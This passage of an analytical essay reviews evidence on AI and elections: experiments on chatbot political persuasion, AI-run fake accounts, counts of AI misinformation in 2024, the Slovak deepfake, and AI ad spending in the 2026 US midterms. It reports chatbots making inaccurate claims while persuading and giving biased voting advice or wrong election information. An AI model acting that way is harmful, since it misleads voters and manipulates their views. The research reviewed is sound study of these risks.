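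*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) makes the opposite case. It argues that language models may remove three limits that have held back microtargeting: the work of profiling people, the work of writing for each of them, and the lack of dialogue.

The larger experiments support the sceptics on tailoring itself. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tried several ways of giving models information about the person they were talking to, including age, gender and party. This increased the persuasion effect (the change in attitude compared with a control group) by 0.43 percentage points on average, and no method added more than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were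 not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They also found no clear advantage for interactive messages, although the larger experiments did find one.

### Persuasion by conversation

In a footnote, Simon, Altay and Mercier mentioned that chatbots might one day form relationships with people on social media and then feed them misinformation. They called this "entirely speculative" and did not discuss it further. Researchers have since tested the simpler case of a single conversation with a chatbot that argues for a position, and found effects that are large for political persuasion.

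A 2025 study in Science by Hackenburg and colleagues tested how persuasive 19 language models were on 707 political issues, with 76,977 British adults taking part. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model, and the difference was 52% for GPT-4.5. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. A model small enough to run on a laptop matched or beat an August 2024 version of GPT-4o after extra training in choosing persuasive replies.

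Another team, including Hause Lin and David Rand, tested chatbots on voters during real election campaigns and published the results in Nature. In the American experiment, 2,306 people talked to a chatbot that supported either Trump or Harris, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Science in Poland reports that when the conversation was about policy, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. Polskie Radio reports that this was roughly four times the effect of video ads in earlier American experiments. In Canada and Poland, the shifts averaged about ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* About one-third of the effect lasted for more than a month, according to a referee's summary in the peer review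 file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders across 18,978 conversations. AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9, even though both groups had time to prepare and could win prizes of up to £1,000. It lost its advantage over coached debaters when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did. AI seems to win largely by producing more factual claims in the time available. In a separate test, people gave more of a £1 bonus to charity after talking with AI than after talking with canvassers.

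Those claims are not always true. In the 2025 study, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. One version of GPT-4o became more persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence, but 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling another model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look more like a by-product of making many claims than the reason people change their minds. In the election experiments, chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although they were told to stick to facts.

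Simon and Altay hoped that AI would persuade best when the evidence was on its side. They cited a study in which a chatbot weakened belief in false conspiracy theories but not in real conspiracies. In the 2026 experiments, however, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite newer work in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

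It is uncertain whether longer relationships with chatbots would be more persuasive. Simon and Altay doubt it, because people rarely change their politics to match a long-term partner's. But people tend to choose partners who already agree with them, which leaves little to change, while a chatbot's owner could aim it at people who disagree with the owner.

### The cost of reach

The participants in these experiments were paid, and Simon and Altay question whether people would talk to a political chatbot otherwise. They quote a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues, who found that AI could match human persuaders when researchers guaranteed it an audience, but that its use in practice was "currently constrained by exposure costs and audience sizes". Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about their own work, since few people outside a paid survey are likely to sit through a 14-minute political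 argument. People may also resist a chatbot whose motives they suspect, as suggested by the 2026 study *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*.

A rough estimate of the effect on a whole electorate has to multiply three numbers:

share of people reached × immediate effect × share of the effect that lasts

In the 2026 experiments, the immediate effect among people the researchers later resurveyed was 12.9 points on a 100-point scale. Five to ten months after the conversation, 1.9 points remained, or about a seventh. The table applies those figures to different levels of reach.

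| Share of electorate that has the conversation | Average change at once | Average change 5–10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.13 points | 0.02 points |
| 10% | 1.3 points | 0.19 points |
| 50% | 6.5 points | 0.95 points |

In a country of ten million voters, the first row corresponds to 100,000 conversations and about 23,000 hours of voters' time. Running the AI would cost little, but a campaign would still have to find 100,000 willing people, and after several months the average opinion would have moved by 0.02 points.

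These points measure agreement with a policy, not votes, and views of well-known candidates may be harder to change. In the American experiment, the effect was 3.9 points, and a third of it remained after a month. At that rate, reaching 1% of voters would move the average by about 0.013 points after a month. The effect of a conversation in the last week of a campaign would have less time to fade, and the effects of repeated conversations might add up, though these experiments didn't test that. But rival campaigns with equally good chatbots would partly cancel each other out.

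Almost no campaign could achieve what the bottom row describes, but an AI company perhaps could. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so a company that wanted to slant the answers would not have to buy an audience. Simon and Altay cannot rule this out, but they expect that people would notice all but the subtlest attempts and that there would be a backlash. Campaigns are also looking for cheaper ways to reach people. They send billions of text messages in each American election cycle. Some campaigns now use AI to hold text conversations with voters, according to reports that Hackenburg and colleagues cite.

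### AI-run accounts

Fake accounts are another way to reach an audience without paying for it. In 2026, researchers warned in Science that networks of AI-run accounts could pose as ordinary people, coordinate with one another and make an opinion seem far more common than it is. Older networks often posted the same text repeatedly. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (Dash and colleagues, 2025) explains that this can work because people are more likely to believe a statement they have seen before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. AI can reword the message for each account, so the copies look like independent opinions.

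Simon and Altay doubt that repetition works as well outside the laboratory. The effect disappears when people distrust the source, and repeating Trump's false statements made Republicans more likely to believe them but Democrats less likely. However, people who run accounts posing as a neighbour or a fellow supporter are trying to get around that distrust.

*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) examines how propagandists use AI, drawing on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India around those countries' 2024 elections. In Taiwan, fact-checkers, journalists and officials saw outright deception as only one part of a wider effort to distort how common certain views appeared online. AI helped propagandists work in several languages and avoid detection. Daepp and colleagues also dispute the usual explanations for the shortage of political deepfakes, including Simon,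 Altay and Mercier's. In India, they found that fear of legal trouble and damage to reputations held people back more than the quality of fakes or the cost of distributing them. Foreign operators using anonymous accounts have much less reason to fear either.

Interviews can establish that people on the front line are seeing these tactics, but not how many accounts are involved or whether they change anyone's mind. The usual exposure figures would not help much, because a fake persona can post opinions without making a false claim. To measure the problem, researchers would have to count posts by fake personas, whether or not the posts are true.

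## How forecasts compare with elections from 2023 to 2026

More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024, the first big election year after ChatGPT's release. Several groups had written about their fears for that year in advance, and some of their forecasts were specific enough to check.

### What forecasters expected

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, based on a survey of 1,490 experts. The same risk came first again in January 2025. Both rankings are hard to check against elections because respondents rated how severe a risk would be, not how likely it was to affect an election, and the category covered all false information, whether or not AI made it.

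Another question in the 2024 survey is easier to test. Respondents picked up to five risks they thought most likely to cause a material crisis on a global scale that year, and 53% chose AI-generated misinformation and disinformation. Only extreme weather was chosen more often, by 66%.

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). About 86% thought the spread of false information through AI, such as deepfakes, deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. But the question covered the next thirty years, so no result from 2024 could prove them wrong.

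Some individuals made bolder forecasts. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, told CNBC in 2023 that the 2024 elections would be "a mess" because social media companies were not protecting people from false AI content. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told the Associated Press that he expected a "tsunami of misinformation", but said he could not prove it and hoped to be wrong. Simon, Altay and Mercier's 2023 paper in effect predicted the opposite.

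These predictions can come partly true. For example, campaigns may use AI heavily without deceiving anyone, or a fake may deceive people without changing how they vote.

### The 2024 counts

Researchers, companies and fact-checkers all tried to count AI content around the 2024 elections, and most of them found little of it.

| What they counted | AI-made | How they found it |
|---|---|---|
| Viral WhatsApp messages in India | About 1% of 1,858 | Users donated their messages |
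| Misinformation that fact-checkers rated on Meta's platforms during major elections | Under 1% | Fact-checkers chose the items |
| Examples of misinformation about the US election | About 6% | Staff of an educational charity collected them |
| Viral cases in the UK election | 16 | Researchers looked for AI cases only |
| Viral cases in the EU and French elections | 11 | Researchers looked for AI cases only |
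| Images in X posts about the US election | About 12% | An AI model classified them |

Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard published the Indian count in Nature in 2024. It is valuable because WhatsApp messages are private, so fact-checkers seldom see them. They asked users to share messages from their groups, then examined those that people had forwarded many times. But they collected the messages before the election campaign peaked, so their figure would not include any late surge.

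Meta's figure, published in December 2024, is the share of all content marked as misinformation by fact-checkers that was AI content about elections, politics and social issues. It covers elections in the United States, India, the EU and several other places. Meta had an interest in a low number, and outsiders could not repeat the count. The News Literacy Project, an American charity that teaches people to judge news, based its 6% figure on a collection of nearly 1,000 examples.

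The British and European cases come from Sam Stockwell's work at the Alan Turing Institute in London. He counted only viral AI fakes and had no total to compare them with, so the 16 cases cannot be converted into a percentage. The number is still informative, because a tsunami of AI disinformation should have produced more than 16 viral fakes in a national campaign.

The 12% figure, which looks like an outlier, measures something different from Meta's figure. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) cites it from an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, who counted AI images whether or not they misled anyone. Their count would include an obvious cartoon of a candidate riding a lion, which Meta's figure would exclude.

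In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan, two computer scientists then at Princeton University, examined how people had used the fakes in a database that WIRED magazine kept that year. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, an American candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to read out a message, and Venezuelan journalists used AI newsreaders to protect themselves from the government. For the deceptive cases, they estimated what similar content would have cost without AI, for instance by hiring an actor or someone skilled in Photoshop. The costs were modest, which supports the view that a shortage of fakes had never been what limited misinformation.

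That argument works better for a single fake than for a thousand. In January 2024, some New Hampshire Democrats got a phone call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary, which he still won. The New Orleans street magician who made the audio said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to Poynter (2024). A human impersonator might have charged a few hundred dollars, which would hardly have stopped the political consultant who ordered the call but would stop someone who wanted a different one for every county. The consultant faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, but a jury acquitted him of the criminal charges in 2025.

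PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* gives a good reason why AI played a small part in the American campaign: politicians with large followings did not need it. Donald Trump repeatedly and falsely said that illegal immigrants were being brought into the country to vote, and by October more than half of Americans said they were worried about noncitizens voting.

Politicians also tried to blame AI for real material. After CNN reported that Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, had made offensive comments on a pornographic forum, he said they were AI-made. Poynter reports that an expert told a local television station that faking them this way would be "nearly impossible". Robinson lost by about 15 points. The case gives little support to the idea of a liar's dividend, though one failed denial does not disprove it.

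### What the counts could miss

A reader who writes for WIRED objected in a comment to Kapoor and Narayanan that they had counted only *known* AI content and left out AI content that nobody had recognised. This is a fair objection to every row of the table. Suppose fact-checkers find 100 false posts and identify one as AI-made. If they missed nine other AI fakes, the true count would be ten out of 109, or about 9%. So even if fact-checkers missed 90% of AI fakes, most misinformation would still be made by older methods, although the figure of "under 1%" would be far too low.

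Fact-checkers also choose what to check, and it is hard to say whether this raises or lowers the numbers. They may pick a deepfake of a presidential candidate over a dull miscaptioned photograph because it makes a better story, but they may never hear of a fake recording in a race for county sheriff.

The bigger problem is that the number of fakes is a poor measure of their effect. One recording released at the right moment may matter more than a thousand AI images that nobody believes. The best-known example of such a recording comes from Slovakia.

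### The Slovak recording

Slovakia voted on 30 September 2023. Two days earlier, an audio recording appeared online in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the election with the journalist Monika Tódová, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs that it had been made with AI. But the denial was harder to spread during the 48-hour pre-election silence, when the media and politicians are supposed to stop campaigning.

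Progressive Slovakia then lost to Smer, Robert Fico's party, by about 18% to 23%. News outlets around the world treated the election as possibly the first swung by a deepfake.

The gap was about 148,000 votes. To account for all of it, the recording would have had to make about 74,000 people, or 2.5% of those who voted, switch from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, or keep about 148,000 Progressive Slovakia supporters at home. Either would be a large effect for one clip in two days, given how hard it is to change votes, but it isn't impossible. A smaller effect could still have cost Progressive Slovakia seats.

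Nobody can say how large the effect was. There is no reliable record of how many people heard the recording, and no one interviewed the same voters before and after it came out. The race was already close and voters were still making up their minds, so any shift in those two days could have had other causes. The people most willing to believe the clip may also have been those who would never have voted for Šimečka. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik argue in *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024) that the focus on the recording has drawn attention away from what made Slovaks receptive to it, including low trust in institutions and years of falsehoods from politicians. That seems a fair criticism of the coverage, but it does not establish that the recording had no effect.

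### Ireland and the Netherlands in 2025

Video generators were much better by late 2025, when two European elections gave the sceptics' verdict on 2024 a further test.

In the last days before Ireland's presidential election of 24 October, a deepfake of a bulletin by the national broadcaster RTÉ showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal. If her supporters had believed it, many might have stayed at home. Connolly called it a fake, and she won with about 63% of the vote. She had only two or three days to respond, about as long as Šimečka, but she was otherwise in a much stronger position because she had a large lead and a well-known broadcaster could disown the bulletin. Šimečka was in a close race and had to reach voters with his denial during the pre-election silence period.

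In the Netherlands, which voted five days later, two members of parliament from Geert Wilders's far-right party turned out to be running a Facebook page that posted AI images of Frans Timmermans, the leader of the main left-wing alliance. Wilders apologised. Timmermans's alliance fell from 25 seats to 20, and Wilders's party from 37 to 26. This result doesn't show that the images hurt the alliance, any more than Connolly's victory shows that the deepfake of her helped her.

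The Dutch campaign also raised a concern that Simon, Altay and Mercier had mostly set aside in 2023, that chatbots would mislead people by accident. The Dutch data protection authority gave four chatbots the views of invented voters, spread evenly across the parties, and asked which party each voter should choose. In more than half of the cases, the first recommendation was either Wilders's party or Timmermans's alliance. In an American test in early 2024, the AI Democracy Projects, run by the news organisation Proof News and the Institute for Advanced Study, asked election officials and other experts to rate five models' answers to questions that voters might ask. The raters judged about half the answers inaccurate, though those models are now long out of date. Neither test measured how many voters asked such questions or acted on the answers, but a voter given the wrong polling date could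 miss the election without being persuaded of anything.

### Spending on AI ads in the 2026 midterms

As the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 approached, some of those who had worried about 2024 said the danger had only been delayed. "We've only seen the tip of the iceberg", said Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, in Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025). By 2026, election officials had also lost much of the training and threat warnings that the federal cybersecurity agency had provided since 2016, according to a speaker in Tech Policy Press' *How AI is reshaping election information ahead of the 2026 US midterms*.

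Linzer's forecast about the use of AI was right. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, published several counts of broadcast television, streaming and online ads made at least partly with AI.

| Count | AI ads found | Spending on them | Share of ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole 2024 cycle | Very few | Under $50,000 | Not reported |
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | 48% |
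| Early September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% |
| To 11 October 2026 | 220 | Over $137 million | 27% |

The Wesleyan Media Project gave the first 2026 count in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* and the October total in *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). After the vote, Deck (2026) reported a higher total from Poynter, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

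The multiple of 3,000 is so large mostly because the 2024 figure was close to zero. Total spending on political ads had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026), and the $187 million for AI ads is less than 2.7% of that. In May, AI ads had made up about 1% of a total approaching $2 billion, so their share of spending grew during the campaign, as did their number.

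The true share is higher, because the trackers could find only some of the ads. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that staff followed news reports, searched for disclaimers and watched for images that looked AI-made. They would not notice a script written by a chatbot or a good synthetic background. Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) describes a survey of political consultants in which 83% used AI tools at work at least once a week, up from 59% a year earlier.

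Republican advertisers paid for 81% of the 220 ads found by October and accounted for 88% of the spending. Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, told Rogelberg that Republican voters were more likely to accept AI because their party's leaders had promoted it (*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026).

### How many of the ads deceived anyone

The $137 million covers every visible use of AI, from stock shots of handshakes to deepfakes of opponents saying things they never said, so it does not measure deception. The project has not published a separate total for deepfakes.

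Some of the ads showed things that never happened, and James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was a frequent target. His opponent Ken Paxton ran an ad in which an AI Talarico wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered a made-up monologue about God and gender. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes an ad by the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee in which he appeared to look into the camera and call radicalised white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat, though he never filmed such a video. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026), a group called Citizens for Sanity showed him singing a parody of "Favorite Things" in a dress. The article also found that campaigns used AI almost exclusively to attack opponents.

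Few viewers could have mistaken the song for real footage, but the clip to camera looked like an ordinary campaign video. Ridout told Rogelberg that people who recognise an ad as AI-generated may still absorb its false claim, much as a caricature can leave an impression. That is plausible, but no one has measured this effect for these ads.

Named campaigns and registered groups paid to show these fakes, whereas forecasters in 2023 had most feared fakes from anonymous accounts. Simon, Altay and Mercier had argued that reaching people costs more than making content, and they expected this to limit the harm. Reaching people still cost more in 2026, but well-funded campaigns could pay for it. In another survey that Greenwood reports, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said. Campaigns still made such videos, and the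 share of ads with a disclaimer fell in each successive count.

The number of people who saw the ads is less clear. The AI ads against Talarico that PolitiFact examined almost six months before the vote had about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook. An impression is one appearance on one screen, so fewer than 1.4 million people saw them there. That total equals less than 0.01% of what Americans saw on Facebook in a single day in early 2023. Television and news reports about the ads will have reached many more people.

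An Iranian operation also placed almost 100 stories attributed to invented reporters. Ad trackers would have missed them because they were not ads. Neither the number of stories nor the output of DC Weekly, the fake American news site, shows whether anyone was persuaded.

### AI in candidates' own material

Paid ads are a small part of what campaigns put out. Gueorguieva and colleagues studied the rest, using websites, emails and X posts from a dataset of 12,977 candidates for American offices from Congress to city hall. The study appeared in November 2026, but its data are from 2023 to 2025, so it covers the run-up to the midterms and not the midterm campaign.

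A commercial detector marked 7.6% of nearly 30,000 text samples as wholly or partly AI-written, and an OpenAI model flagged 6.1% of about 105,000 images. AI content increased significantly between 2024 and 2025 in races for the US House and state legislatures. Incumbents used about 20% less of it than challengers.

The 6.1% figure for images is uncertain. The researchers tested the model on 340 images, half of which an earlier study had labelled as AI-made. It wrongly flagged about 18 images (5.2% of the 340), or roughly one in ten of the 170 genuine ones. At that rate, it would flag more than 6.1% of a collection with no AI images. Its false-alarm rate must have been lower on the campaigns' images, but we can't tell how many of the images it flagged were AI-made. The model also missed about a third of the AI images in the test. The increase over time is better evidence than the level, because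 a constant error rate would not produce an increase.

The researchers found only one disclosure of AI use on all the websites and none in 505 posts with flagged images. Candidates in states with laws on AI in elections used about as much AI as those elsewhere, although federal candidates used slightly less where such a law applied. Most of these laws cover only "materially deceptive" content, which doesn't include a policy page that a chatbot helped to write. Like the advertising counts, this study is evidence of growing AI use and of secrecy about it, but not of deception.

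### Whether AI changed votes

None of the midterm figures measures votes. Losing candidates sometimes give their own explanations, but they are hardly neutral. A candidate for mayor in Louisiana, for example, blamed his defeat partly on a deepfake ad.

The ads' total effect would not measure AI's contribution either, because most of the $187 million would have paid for attack ads anyway. AI's contribution is the difference between the effect of the ads that ran and the effect of those that would have run instead. Political ads usually change few votes, so an AI ad would have to work considerably better than an ordinary one to change the result of a race that wasn't very close. But the midterms had hundreds of races, and some will have been very close.

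Researchers may be able to estimate that difference because television markets often divide neighbouring counties that are otherwise alike. If a deepfake ran on one side of a boundary and a conventional attack on the other, comparing how the two sides voted would give a rough answer, provided the campaign did not choose where to run the deepfake based on how people there were already likely to vote.
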